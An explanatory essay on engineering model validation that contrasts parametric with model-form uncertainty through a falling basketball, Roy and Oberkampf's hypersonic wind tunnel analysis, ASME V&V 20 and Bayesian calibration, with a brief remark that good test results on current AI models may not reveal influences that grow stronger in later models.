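# Parametric and model-form uncertainty in engineering validation, and what the distinction implies for AI

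## Uncertain inputs and missing physics

Engineers use computer simulations to predict how a bridge, a rocket nozzle or a reactor will behave in conditions that they cannot test cheaply, or cannot test at all. Every such prediction is somewhat wrong, and a branch of engineering deals with estimating how wrong. Parametric uncertainty is the doubt that comes from the values put into the equations, such as a stiffness that nobody measured well or an air density that changes with the weather. Model-form uncertainty is the doubt about the equations themselves, which may be wrong or leave out something that matters, and even perfect input values would not correct those errors. It is usually harder to estimate than parametric uncertainty, because the calculation contains no information about what the equations leave out.

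### What a model is and how engineers check it

A mathematical model is a set of equations that describes some part of the world. Often these are differential equations, which give the rate at which one quantity changes with another. Few of them have exact solutions that can be written down, so engineers write a program, called the computational model, that solves them approximately. It takes inputs, such as an object's mass and starting speed, and parameters, which are constants such as the strength of gravity. The numerical output that a decision depends on, perhaps a peak temperature or a load, is the quantity of interest. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a committee's survey of the field, always describes accuracy with respect to a stated quantity of interest, because the same simulation may predict the average stress in a component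 well and the maximum stress badly.

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and estimating the remaining numerical error. It needs no experiment. Engineers run the program on problems with known exact answers, and they rerun the real problem with finer steps to see how much the answer changes.

Validation means measuring how accurate the model is by comparing its results with experiment. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) ties this accuracy to the model's intended use, so a model may be good enough for one job but not for another. The National Research Council defines verification as measuring how far the program is from its equations and validation as measuring how far the model is from the world, so both are matters of degree.

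Uncertainty quantification combines the errors and uncertainties into an estimate of how far the real quantity of interest may lie from the computed one, expressed, for example, as an interval or a probability distribution.

### Three sources of error

Errors enter a prediction through the inputs, through the numerical approximation and through the form of the model. The same three appear in ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, as the reasons why all models are wrong. (VVUQ stands for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.)

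A companion example, ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), quantifies each. It predicts how far a 0.2 kg ball will fly when a machine launches it at 50 m/s and 45 degrees. The program calculates the flight in small time steps, and with steps no shorter than 0.05 s, the numerical error in the range is about 2.8 m. Four inputs are uncertain: the air density, the launch speed, the launch angle and the drag coefficient, a number that expresses how strongly air resists a given shape. Together they give the predicted range a standard deviation of about 5.9 m. Ten experimental launches average 80.3 m, while the model's average is 86.6 m. ASME attributes this gap of about 6.3 m to the form of the model, whose equations leave out wind, spin and the roughness of the ball. The comparison doesn't fully justify that attribution, because a drag coefficient set too low or a coarse time step would also make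 the predicted range too long, and it takes further work to determine which source produced the gap.

Engineers have not given the three sources equal attention. The National Research Council found that common practice concentrated on carrying input uncertainty through the computer model, with much less effort spent on everything else. This is because an engineer with a working program can easily vary its inputs, while estimating model-form error requires an experiment under the right conditions.

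### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Engineers also classify uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between parametric and model-form uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation, such as gusts of wind or differences between parts from the same production line. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

An example from the National Research Council shows why the difference matters even when the probabilities are equal. Suppose a factory's process spoils one weapon in ten at random. Now suppose instead that the manufacturing is perfect but the design rests on speculative science, which experts think has a 10% chance of being wrong. In both cases, each weapon has a 10% chance of failing. In the first case, the chance that two given weapons both fail is 1%, and the chance that a large stockpile fails entirely is negligible.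 In the second, both chances are 10%, because every weapon fails if the science is wrong. Buying more weapons therefore reduces the risk from random manufacturing defects but not the risk from mistaken science.

Uncertainty in an input can be aleatory or epistemic. Air density at launch varies from day to day, so its uncertainty is aleatory. The strength of gravity at a given spot is a fixed number that engineers may not know exactly, so its uncertainty is epistemic. Many inputs have both kinds. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from a limited record, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves with more data.

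Model-form uncertainty, by contrast, is epistemic, because further experiments or a better model can reduce it (Roy and Oberkampf, *Validation*, 2012). A force missing from the model biases every prediction made in the same conditions in the same direction, just as the bad science disables every weapon. Averaging over many runs of the model does not remove this error.

These labels depend partly on who is doing the modelling. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if not. Researchers also disagree about notation. Roy and Oberkampf would express pure lack of knowledge as an interval with no probabilities inside it, whereas the National Research Council uses ordinary probability for both kinds and accepts that others may have good reasons not to.

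### A dropped basketball

One calculation is enough to show how differently wrong inputs and missing physics behave. Someone drops a basketball from rest and wants to know how long it takes to reach the ground. The simplest model contains only gravity, and its answer is

t = √(2h/g)

where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 10 m this gives 1.43 s, and from 100 m it gives 4.52 s.

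Take the input first. Since g sits under a square root, a value of g that is 1% too high makes the time 0.5% too short. This holds at every height. From 10 m the error is 0.007 s and from 100 m it is 0.02 s. (In reality physicists know g far better than this. The National Research Council, which uses falling balls as its own running example, treats g as uncertain only to stand in for the less familiar constants of real problems.)

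The model has no air resistance in it, and a basketball is large and light. For an object of this size and speed the drag force is ½CρAv², where C is the drag coefficient, ρ the density of the air, A the cross-section of the ball and v its speed. As the ball speeds up, drag grows until it balances the weight, and from then on the ball gains no more speed. The lecture notes *Projectile motion with air resistance* contain the derivation for a ball falling from rest. The limiting speed is

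v_T = √(2mg/(CρA))

and the speed after a time t is v_T tanh(gt/v_T), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. Adding up this speed over time gives the distance fallen. Setting that distance equal to h and solving for the time gives

t = (v_T/g) · arcosh(exp(gh/v_T²))

where exp is the exponential function and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine, a standard function on scientific calculators.

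A basketball with a mass of 0.62 kg, a radius of 0.12 m and a drag coefficient of 0.5 has a limiting speed, v_T, of 21.2 m/s in air of density 1.2 kg/m³. For a drop from 100 m, gh/v_T² is 2.19, its exponential is 8.93, and the arcosh of that is 2.88. Multiplying by v_T/g, which is 2.16 s, gives a fall time of 6.2 s. The same steps give 1.48 s for a drop from 10 m.

| Height | Time without drag | Time with drag | Error from missing drag | Effect of a 1% error in gravity |
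|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.43 s | 1.48 s | 0.05 s (4%) | 0.01 s (0.5%) |
| 20 m | 2.02 s | 2.17 s | 0.15 s (7%) | 0.01 s (0.5%) |
| 40 m | 2.86 s | 3.28 s | 0.4 s (15%) | 0.01 s (0.5%) |
| 60 m | 3.50 s | 4.29 s | 0.8 s (23%) | 0.02 s (0.5%) |
| 100 m | 4.52 s | 6.21 s | 1.7 s (38%) | 0.02 s (0.5%) |

The percentages for drag show how much longer the fall takes than the simple model predicts. They grow almost in proportion to height, by a little under 0.4 percentage points per metre, while the percentage for gravity is the same at every height. An analyst who followed the common practice of propagating only the 1% uncertainty in gravity through the simple model would report a fall time from 100 m of 4.52 ± 0.02 s. The ball would land 1.7 s later than predicted, an error about 75 times the stated uncertainty.

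The size of the error depends as much on how the model is used as on the equation. A 7 kg bowling ball with a radius of 0.11 m falls under the same forces, but leaving out drag makes its predicted fall time from 100 m only about 3% too short. The simple model would be accurate enough for many purposes.

Adding drag to the model makes the drag coefficient and the air density inputs, so what was a model-form error becomes parametric uncertainty, which is much easier to handle. With an air density of 1.29 kg/m³, the default in Nave's online calculator *Freefall From Specified Height*, the time from 100 m becomes 6.3 s. Raising the drag coefficient by 10% also adds less than 0.2 s. But the National Research Council points out that the coefficient depends on the speed and smoothness of the ball, so a model with a single fixed value is still a simplification. The 6.2 s in the table, treated here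 as the true value, is also the output of a model, though a much better one.

Numerical error can also hide missing physics. Suppose a program solves the gravity-only model in steps of 0.1 s, each time moving the ball at the speed it had when the step began. Because the ball is always speeding up, the program moves it a little too slowly, and it lands about 0.05 s late. From 10 m that gives 1.48 s, which is the correct time with drag, because the numerical error cancels the error from leaving drag out. From 100 m the same program gives about 4.57 s, which no longer matches the correct time. This is a good reason to do verification before validation. Checking the program's 10 m result against the exact solution of the gravity-only equation, 1.43 s, would show that the steps were too long before anybody took the match with experiment as a success.

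### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the program is sound and somebody tests the gravity-only model by dropping a basketball from 10 m. The timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 s, the figure in the National Research Council's example, and the experimenter accepts the model if the measured time falls within 0.2 s of the prediction. A perfect model would pass this test about 95 times in 100 and the model without drag about 92 times in 100, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

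Repeating the drop from the same height about fifteen times would reduce the random error of the average enough for the 0.05 s gap to begin to stand out, provided the stopwatch kept accurate time. Measuring impact speed would also help, because the model's error is larger for speed than for time. For a 10 m drop, the simple model predicts 14.0 m/s, but the speed with drag is 12.6 m/s, so the error is 11%, compared with 4% for the time. A single drop from 40 m would almost certainly be enough to reveal the model's error, but it would require a tall enough tower. Adjusting the value of gravity until the predicted and measured times agreed would improve the match, but the model would still omit drag.

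Often the experimenter has no tower from which to test a 100 m fall. The model passed at 10 m, which is inside its validation domain (the range of conditions where anyone has compared it with experiment), but the experimenter needs a prediction for 100 m, which is outside. For falls of 10 m, the model is accurate to within the timing error. With the basketball, anyone can work out how much that result counts as evidence about untested conditions, because the physics of drag is old and well measured. In most cases of practical interest, the engineer does not know which term is missing from the model, or whether one is.

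People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Developers base their safety arguments largely on tests of current models, while they build more capable ones and deploy them in situations the tests did not include. If some influence on behaviour is weak in today's models but strong in later ones, good test results today would not reveal it.

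## Adding up the uncertainties in one prediction

The basketball model lacked drag, and a formula for drag already existed. But an engineer who doesn't know what a model leaves out has to estimate its error from tests, then decide how large that error might be under conditions nobody has tested. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) gives a procedure for this that also accounts for uncertain inputs and numerical error. It demonstrates the procedure on a wind tunnel example simple enough to check by hand.

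### A tunnel that must stay above 80 K

Air starts almost at rest in a chamber at about 1,200 K and 20 MPa, roughly 200 times atmospheric pressure. It flows through a throat 1 cm in radius, expands into a much wider passage and reaches about eight times the speed of sound (Mach 8) in the test section, where engineers place the object they want to study. The expansion cools the air. Below 80 K it can condense, which spoils the flow and may damage the object. The quantity of interest is the air temperature at the start of the test section, and engineers must be 95% confident that it will be at least 80 K.

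The model uses conservation equations for mass, momentum and energy along the length of the tunnel, and it leaves out friction. A single run with the best-guess inputs gives 85.3 K, a margin of 5.3 K, but one run doesn't show how often the air will be colder.

Roy and Oberkampf treat two inputs as uncertain. One is the chamber temperature, called the stagnation temperature because the air there is at rest. It varies from run to run, and they describe it with a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K.

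The other uncertain input is the effective radius of the test section. Air slows near the wall and forms a boundary layer, which leaves less room for the fast flow in the middle. The layer is thinner if its flow is smooth (laminar) than if it is turbulent, and nobody knows which it is at 20 MPa. Separate boundary-layer simulations give an effective radius of 0.14 m for laminar flow and 0.13 m for turbulent flow. Roy and Oberkampf therefore enter the radius as an interval from 0.13 to 0.14 m and treat no value inside it as more likely than another.

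### From uncertain inputs to a probability box

Monte Carlo sampling runs the model many times, each time with a randomly drawn value of the uncertain input. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the stagnation temperature that has that fraction of the distribution below it. A draw of 0.10 corresponds to 1,149 K. The program then solves the flow equations with that value and gets a test-section temperature of about 81.7 K. In this model the two temperatures are proportional. A draw of 0.02 corresponds to a stagnation temperature of 1,118 K and gives 79.5 K in the test section, which is cold enough for condensation. Sorting the results from coldest to warmest produces a cumulative curve, which shows the fraction of runs at or below each temperature.

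The radius needs different treatment because the interval shows only which values are possible, not how likely each one is. Mixing values picked from the interval with the random draws would give the radius a probability distribution for which nobody has evidence. Roy and Oberkampf therefore nest two loops. The outer loop fixes a radius, and the inner loop draws 100 stagnation temperatures to produce one cumulative curve for that radius. They split the interval into ten equal parts and take one radius from each, including both end points, which gives ten curves from 1,000 runs. The number of runs grows quickly with more interval inputs. They recommend combining at least three values of each interval input with all the others, so six such inputs would need at least 729 combinations, each with its own inner loop.

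The outer edges of the ten curves form a probability box, or p-box. The spread of temperatures along each edge comes from random variation, while the gap between the edges comes from lack of knowledge. At any temperature, the box gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

A normal approximation shows roughly where the edges lie. At the laminar radius, the average temperature is 85.3 K and the standard deviation is 2.8 K, so about 3% of runs fall below 80 K. At the turbulent radius, the air expands less and stays warmer. The standard formula for frictionless nozzle flow gives an average of about 91 K, and almost no runs fall below 80 K. If only the uncertainty in its inputs is counted, the tunnel has at most about a 3% chance of condensation and meets the 95% requirement.

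The order of the loops can matter, as Roy and Balch (2012) explain in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*. The interval belongs in the outer loop if the unknown quantity is a fixed constant, or at least unrelated to the random inputs. If it might depend on them, the random draw belongs in the outer loop, and the inner loop searches the whole interval at every draw. One of their test functions is Z = (X + Y − 1)², where X is random and uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is known only to lie between 0 and 1. If Y is fixed, the chance that Z is at most 0.04 lies between 20% and 40%. If Y may depend on X, the chance can be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, it is 100% if Y always equals 1 − X, because Z is then always zero. In the wind tunnel, a hotter chamber and a narrower passage each raise the temperature regardless of the other,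 so both orders give the same box.

### The numerical error

The program divides the tunnel into cells along its length and solves the equations approximately in each. To find out how much error this causes, Roy and Oberkampf run the best-guess case with 128, 256 and 512 cells and get 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The first doubling raises the answer by 0.517 K and the second by 0.130 K, about a quarter as much, as expected from a method whose error is proportional to the square of the cell size.

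If every further doubling also divided the change by four, the remaining changes would add about 0.04 K in total. This method, called Richardson extrapolation, estimates the exact solution of the equations at 85.998 K. The 128-cell program, which Roy and Oberkampf use for all the other runs, is therefore about 0.69 K too cold. They multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25 to get a numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K. The extrapolation is reliable only when the cells are small enough for the changes to shrink in this regular way, which Roy and Oberkampf warn is extremely difficult to achieve in complex simulations.

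### The area between two curves

Estimating model-form uncertainty requires experimental data. Roy and Oberkampf used synthetic data in this example, which they made by adding an assumed bias and random measurement error to the model's own output. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation but is not evidence about any real tunnel.

The three imaginary experiments take place at 7, 10 and 12 MPa, pressures low enough for the boundary layer to be laminar. At 10 MPa there are ten measured temperatures, from 78.5 to 86.4 K. Plotted as a cumulative curve they form a staircase that climbs by 0.1 at each measurement. The model, run for the same conditions, gives a smooth curve that lies further to the right, at warmer temperatures. The area validation metric is the area between the two:

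d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

Here x is the temperature, F the model's cumulative curve and Sₙ the staircase from n measurements. Probability has no unit, so the area is in kelvins. When one curve lies entirely to one side of the other, the area is the difference between the two averages. The measurements average 82.4 K and the model 85.3 K, a difference of 2.9 K, and Roy and Oberkampf compute an area of 2.89 K. When the curves cross, the area also reflects differences in spread, so a model with the right average but too little variation still has a d above zero.

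The metric attributes the whole disagreement to the model's form, although Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that some of it may come from poorly known inputs. Random measurement error also widens the staircase, and because the model does not simulate the thermometer, the metric counts this extra width as disagreement too.

Poor information can also favour the model. If the experimenters recorded some input only as a wide interval, the model's prediction for the test becomes a p-box, and a measurement anywhere inside the box gives d = 0. Roy and Oberkampf consider this leeway appropriate because the experiment produced no evidence of disagreement. But a badly documented experiment can then produce d = 0 as easily as an accurate model can.

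### Carrying the error to 20 MPa

The metric is 3.1 K at 7 MPa, 2.89 K at 10 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf fit a straight line through these three values,

d = 3.518 − 0.0608p

where p is the pressure in MPa, and at 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K. They then calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the metric from a new experiment at that pressure should fall if the straight line holds. Its half-width is

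P = t · s · √(1 + 1/N + (p − p̄)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where N is the number of experiments, the pᵢ are their pressures, p̄ is the average of those pressures and s is the typical distance of the points from the line, here 0.024 K. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples. With three points and two fitted numbers it is 12.71, whereas with plenty of data it would be about 2. The square root grows with distance from the tested pressures and reaches 3.1 at 20 MPa. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.97 K.

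The metric at 20 MPa is therefore 2.30 ± 0.97 K. Roy and Oberkampf take the upper end, 3.27 K, as the model-form uncertainty.

### The total

They widen the p-box on each side by 3.27 K for model-form uncertainty and another 0.86 K for numerical error. The widened box shows, with 95% confidence, a chance of up to 25% that the air temperature will fall below 80 K. The tunnel therefore fails its requirement, and they recommend a higher stagnation temperature.

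The normal approximation used above for the inputs allows a rough check. The laminar curve is the cold edge of the box, and each allowance shifts that edge towards lower temperatures.

| Uncertainties included | Average temperature at the cold edge | Chance of falling below 80 K |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 85.3 K | 3% |
| Inputs and numerical error | 84.4 K | 6% |
| Inputs and model form | 82.0 K | 24% |
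| All three | 81.2 K | 34% |

With all three included, the check gives 34%, not the published 25%. The published figure is close to the result without the numerical error, although Roy and Oberkampf describe adding it. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because a probability of this size estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Both figures are far above the permitted 5%, so the decision is the same. By the same approximation, a stagnation temperature of about 1,250 K would satisfy the requirement if the run-to-run variation stayed at the same percentage and neither allowance changed.

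One could also argue for leaving out the numerical allowance, because the comparison with measurements already includes the numerical error. The 2.89 K gap at 10 MPa is between the measurements and the result of the 128-cell program, which is 0.7 K too cold. With an exact solution, the gap would have been about 3.6 K. The numerical error cancels part of the model-form error, as it did in the basketball program that took steps of 0.1 s, so adding 0.86 K counts some of the numerical error twice. In their encyclopedia article on validation, Roy and Oberkampf concede that uncertainties do not necessarily add in this way.

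Widening the box on both sides is also questionable. The measurements at 10 MPa average almost 3 K colder than the model predicts, but the metric uses an absolute value, so it loses the direction of the error. The method therefore allows for the air being 3.27 K warmer than predicted as well as 3.27 K colder. The allowance on the warm side does no harm when the danger is condensation, but if the danger were overheating, it would add a large margin in the direction opposite to the observed error.

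Despite these objections, the table shows how much the model-form estimate matters. An analyst who propagated only the inputs would have approved the tunnel.

### What three tests can support

The ±0.97 K depends on how closely the three points follow a line, and they follow it suspiciously well. The ten measurements at 10 MPa have a standard deviation of 2.2 K, so their average has a standard error of about 0.7 K, and the metric calculated from them is uncertain by about as much. The regression leaves out this uncertainty and uses only the scatter about the line, 0.024 K, which is nearly thirty times smaller. Real experiments with ten noisy measurements each would rarely give points this close to a line.

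Suppose the metrics at 7 and 12 MPa are also uncertain by 0.7 K. The fall from 3.1 to 2.8 K is then well within the noise, and the value of the line at 20 MPa is uncertain by about ±4 K instead of ±1 K. The model-form allowance would rise to more than 6 K, and the chance of condensation could be well over half. *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space* (Romero, 2020), a comparison of validation methods from Sandia National Laboratories, illustrates how little can be learned from small samples. An engineer who fits a normal distribution to eight measurements and takes its central 95% range will cover the true central 95% only about 26% of the time.

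The straight line is also an assumption. It slopes downward, so the estimated error shrinks as the model is applied further from its test conditions, and would reach zero at about 58 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf's general formula replaces any negative value with zero before adding the prediction interval, which prevents an absurd result but doesn't make the trend more believable. They note that other kinds of curve are possible, depending on the data. Three points give little basis for choosing one.

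More laminar tests would narrow the interval around the line, but they would not show what happens if the boundary layer at 20 MPa is turbulent. Roy and Balch state that the extrapolation does not account for different physics at the prediction condition, and suggest asking experts how much the uncertainty should change in such cases. The "95% confidence" in the final result covers scatter about a line fitted to laminar tests, but not the possibility that turbulence would change the error in some other way. The framework also does not deal with tests that measured a different quantity from the one of interest, or with data that come mostly from distantly related systems.

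### Where the inputs end and the model's form begins

Roy and Oberkampf do allow for turbulence in one way, through the radius. Their flow equations leave out friction, so they cannot produce a boundary layer. This missing physics would normally count as model-form uncertainty. Roy and Oberkampf turn it into an uncertain input by simulating the boundary layer separately and expressing the result as an effective radius. Similarly, adding drag to the basketball model replaced missing physics with a drag coefficient to be measured.

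So the analyst partly decides which uncertainty counts as parametric and which as model-form. Another engineer could have kept the radius at 0.14 m and treated any effect of turbulence as model error. The laminar tests would then have given no information about that effect, and the final figure would have omitted it without any sign of the omission. Using the interval is clearly better, because it brings knowledge from outside the tests into the calculation. But it works only for physics that somebody has thought of and can express as a number in the existing equations, and it covers only one consequence of turbulence, the narrowing of the passage.

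The interval does not affect the decision in this case, because turbulence makes the air warmer and the laminar state sets the cold edge of the box. Roy and Balch apply the same method to a supersonic nozzle that must produce 2,600 N of thrust, again with synthetic data and an unknown boundary-layer state. There turbulence reduces the thrust, so the turbulent state determines the worst case. When only the input uncertainties are counted, the nozzle meets its requirement. After allowances of 45.3 N for model form and 36.8 N for numerical error are added, the chance of a shortfall is up to 22%.

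### Intervals or degrees of belief

A Bayesian analyst would describe the unknown radius with probabilities, understood as degrees of belief. If the analyst spreads belief evenly from 0.13 to 0.14 m and keeps both of the other allowances in full, the normal approximation gives about a 13% chance of condensation. Treating the radius as an interval instead gives a range of probabilities with an upper limit of 34%.

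A single probability is easier to use because an operator can multiply it by the cost of a damaged experiment and compare the result with the cost of heating the air further. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012), which compares several methods, finds that Bayesian validation results can go directly into a reliability calculation, whereas the area metric has no direct interpretation. The Bayesian approach also uses partial knowledge. A specialist who was fairly sure that the layer at 20 MPa would be turbulent could assign more probability to values near 0.13 m, which an interval does not allow. Bayesian analysts can likewise give the model's own error a probability distribution and update it with the test results.

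The objection is that treating all values as equally likely is itself a claim, and it can make a prediction look safer than the evidence justifies. When Roy and Balch give the nozzle's exit radius a uniform distribution, the thrust achieved with 95% probability is 2,689 N, before any allowance for model form or numerical error. When they use an interval for the radius instead, the guaranteed thrust is 2,648 N. The extra 41 N comes entirely from assuming that every radius is equally likely. If the boundary layer is always turbulent, every run will have the lower thrust, and there will be no higher-thrust runs to offset it.

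When so little is known about the boundary layer, the interval seems the better choice for a safety requirement, because the decision then does not depend on a distribution that nobody can defend. But intervals always include the worst combination of inputs, so in a model with many interval inputs the box may become too wide to support any decision, even when that combination is very improbable.

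### The ASME comparison error

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20, has a narrower aim. Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, says in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* that it grew out of a US Navy research programme in the late 1990s. The programme used towing-tank experiments on model ships to find out whether designers of naval vessels could rely on flow simulations.

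The method starts from the comparison error, E = S − D, where S is the simulated value and D the measured one. This difference contains the model's error together with errors from the inputs, the numerical solution and the measurement. The standard estimates the last three and combines them into a validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then probably lies within E ± u_val. If the errors follow a normal distribution, E ± 2u_val contains it about 95% of the time. When E is much larger than u_val, the model error is roughly E. When E is smaller than u_val, the test shows only that the model error is no larger than about the other errors combined.

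The method, applied roughly to the synthetic test at 10 MPa, gives E = 85.3 − 82.4 = 2.9 K. The average of the ten measurements has a standard uncertainty of 0.7 K, which already includes the run-to-run variation in stagnation temperature. Taking half of the 0.86 K as the standard numerical uncertainty makes u_val about 0.8 K. The model is therefore between about 1.3 and 4.6 K too warm. Unlike the area metric, this method shows the direction of the error and accounts for the small number of measurements. But it compares only averages, so it would not reveal an error in the model's spread.

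The two methods also treat numerical error differently. V&V 20 combines it with the other uncertainties as the square root of a sum of squares, which assumes that the errors are independent and will partly cancel. Roy and Oberkampf instead add the allowances in full, because numerical error behaves like a fixed bias. Running the same 128-cell program again gives the same 0.69 K error. For the tunnel, adding 3.27 K and 0.86 K gives 4.1 K and a 34% chance of condensation, while combining them as squares gives 3.4 K and a 25% chance. The 25% happens to match the published figure, though the paper describes simple addition. Roy and Oberkampf have the better argument here, since the size and direction of the error are nearly the same in every run.

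A larger difference is that V&V 20 applies only to the conditions of the experiment. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that it estimates the model error at a specified validation point and is not a pass-or-fail test. Romero notes that it has no established way to extrapolate the result, so it would give no estimate of model error for the tunnel at 20 MPa. That is defensible, because three laminar tests only weakly support the 3.27 K, but an operator who has to choose a stagnation temperature still needs some allowance for model error.

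The standard is more useful for improving a model. Its worked example, a heat exchanger made of tubes with metal fins, repeats the comparison with a model that includes the limited conduction of heat across the joint between fin and tube.

Romero criticizes the area metric for other reasons. Many different mismatches between two curves can have the same area, so one cannot tell from a value of 2.89 K whether the model's average or its spread is wrong. Shifting the curve by that amount can correct at most one percentile exactly. Romero prefers to compare the percentile that matters for the decision, such as the coldest 5% of runs, and to extrapolate the error in that percentile.

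*Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019), from Virginia Tech, tested the rival methods against a known answer. It used detailed simulations of a wing section with a flap as the true values and a much simpler theory as the model. It compared the area metric, a modified version with confidence intervals for small samples, V&V 20 and a Bayesian correction for the model's error. A method did well if its uncertainty band contained the true lift and moment without being needlessly wide. The modified area metric generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large, and the Bayesian correction did best when plentiful data covered the whole application domain. The wind tunnel example has three tests and a prediction at well over one and a half times the highest tested pressure, so it falls where the modified metric generally did best. The modification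 also addresses the weakness described above, that the original metric ignores the uncertainty that comes from having only a handful of measurements.

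## How fitting parameters hides errors in a model's form

In the wind tunnel example, Roy and Oberkampf compared the model with measurements without adjusting its parameters. Engineers often adjust the parameters first, so that the model's output matches the measurements as closely as possible. They call this calibration, and it may be the only way to get a value for a parameter that nobody can measure directly. But calibration changes only the parameters, so it can't supply what the equations leave out. Instead, the best-fitting values shift to compensate, and the model then agrees with the measurements even though its equations are incomplete.

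### Gravity that stands in for drag

Suppose the experimenter with the basketball does not look up g but fits it to drops from 10 m, which take 1.48 s on average. Solving t = √(2h/g) for g gives

g = 2h/t² = 20/1.48² ≈ 9.1 m/s²

With this value, the gravity-only model matches the 10 m drop exactly. For 100 m it predicts about 4.7 s, but the ball takes 6.2 s. Fitting has removed all the error that the experimenter can see, but only about a tenth of the error at 100 m.

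Repeating the drop makes the experimenter more confident but no more accurate. If a single timing has a random error of 0.1 s, averaging 100 drops reduces it to about 0.01 s. The fitted g is then 9.1 ± 0.1 m/s², and the prediction for 100 m is 4.68 ± 0.03 s. The true fall time differs from this prediction by almost fifty standard errors. After 10,000 drops, the stated uncertainties are ten times smaller, but the fitted g and the prediction have the same wrong values.

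Testing at different heights would expose the problem. Drops from 20 m give a fitted g of 8.5 m/s² and drops from 60 m give 6.5, although gravity should not depend on the height of the tower. Measuring impact speed would also help, because the fitted model predicts 13.5 m/s at 10 m, which is too high. Neither discrepancy shows up if every test uses the same height and records only the time. The exercise is standard in teaching calibration, and Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, course material for nuclear physicists, credits the statistician Dave Higdon with making it popular.

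The best-fitting value can therefore differ from the real one. In *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*, Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this for reactor simulations but treat the two values as the same by convention, since nobody can learn the real one. This convention is harmless for someone who only needs predictions at 10 m, but it misleads someone who wants to know the strength of gravity.

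### A straight line fitted to a curve

Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, give an example in which the fit is visibly imperfect and the false confidence appears anyway. The true relationship is

y = 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³)

and the data are 100 equally spaced measurements between x = 0 and x = 2, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.05. An analyst who doesn't know about the curve fits a straight line, y = c₀ + c₁x. The true values of c₀ and c₁ are both 1.

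The analyst uses Bayesian calibration, which starts from a prior distribution (here, any c₀ from 0 to 2 and any c₁ from 0 to 5, all equally likely) and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value after the measurements. With such a broad prior and normally distributed errors, the posterior peaks at the ordinary least-squares line, where c₀ ≈ 0.77 and c₁ ≈ 1.56. The posterior standard deviation of each parameter is about 0.01. The true intercept is more than 20 standard deviations from the estimate, and the true slope is more than 60.

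The standard deviations are so small because they depend only on the measurement noise and the number and spacing of the points. The calculation assumes that some straight line is correct and that every departure from it is noise. The line with the true coefficients, 1 + x, runs below the curve everywhere except at zero, so it fits badly and calibration yields a different line.

As data accumulate, nearly all the probability collects on the line that comes closest to the curve within the tested range, even though that line is wrong. If the first 100 points make one line a thousand times more probable than another, a second, similar set of 100 multiplies the odds by a thousand again, to a million to one, although both lines are wrong.

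At x = 2, the fitted line predicts a measurement of 3.9 ± 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the true value is 4.2. At x = 4, it predicts 7.0 ± 0.1, but the true value is 13. The stated uncertainty hardly grows because it doesn't account for the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

In this case, a careful analyst would notice that the line is the wrong form, because its typical gap from the curve is 0.12, more than twice the measurement noise, and a plot of the gaps would show an obvious bend. The basketball experimenter who drops the ball from a single height has no such gaps to plot.

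### Kennedy and O'Hagan's extra term

The standard remedy comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who illustrated it with a release of nuclear material at Tomsk in Russia and a simulated nuclear accident. They add the model's own error to the equation as another unknown:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is the measurement and x the test conditions, such as the drop height. The computer model's output is η, which depends on the conditions and on the parameters θ, such as g. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the model at those conditions, and ε is the random measurement error. For the basketball with the true g, δ is the error from missing drag, 0.05 s at 10 m and 1.7 s at 100 m. (The original version also multiplies η by an unknown constant, which later users often leave out.)

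Since δ is an unknown function, not a single number, the analyst needs a probability distribution over functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, in which the values of δ at any set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution. The average is usually zero, so that before seeing data the analyst expects the model to be too high as often as too low. A formula sets how strongly the values at two conditions x and x′ are correlated. A common choice is

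exp(−(x − x′)²/ρ²)

where ρ is a length that the analyst chooses or estimates. If ρ is 0.35, the correlation is 0.92 for conditions 0.1 apart, 0.37 for conditions 0.35 apart and 0.0003 for conditions 1 apart.

The method therefore works well close to the data, where the measured discrepancies largely determine δ and adding δ to the model's output corrects the prediction. It fails far from the data, where the correlation is almost zero, so δ returns to an average of zero with its full original spread. The prediction there is the calibrated model's output with a wide uncertainty band.

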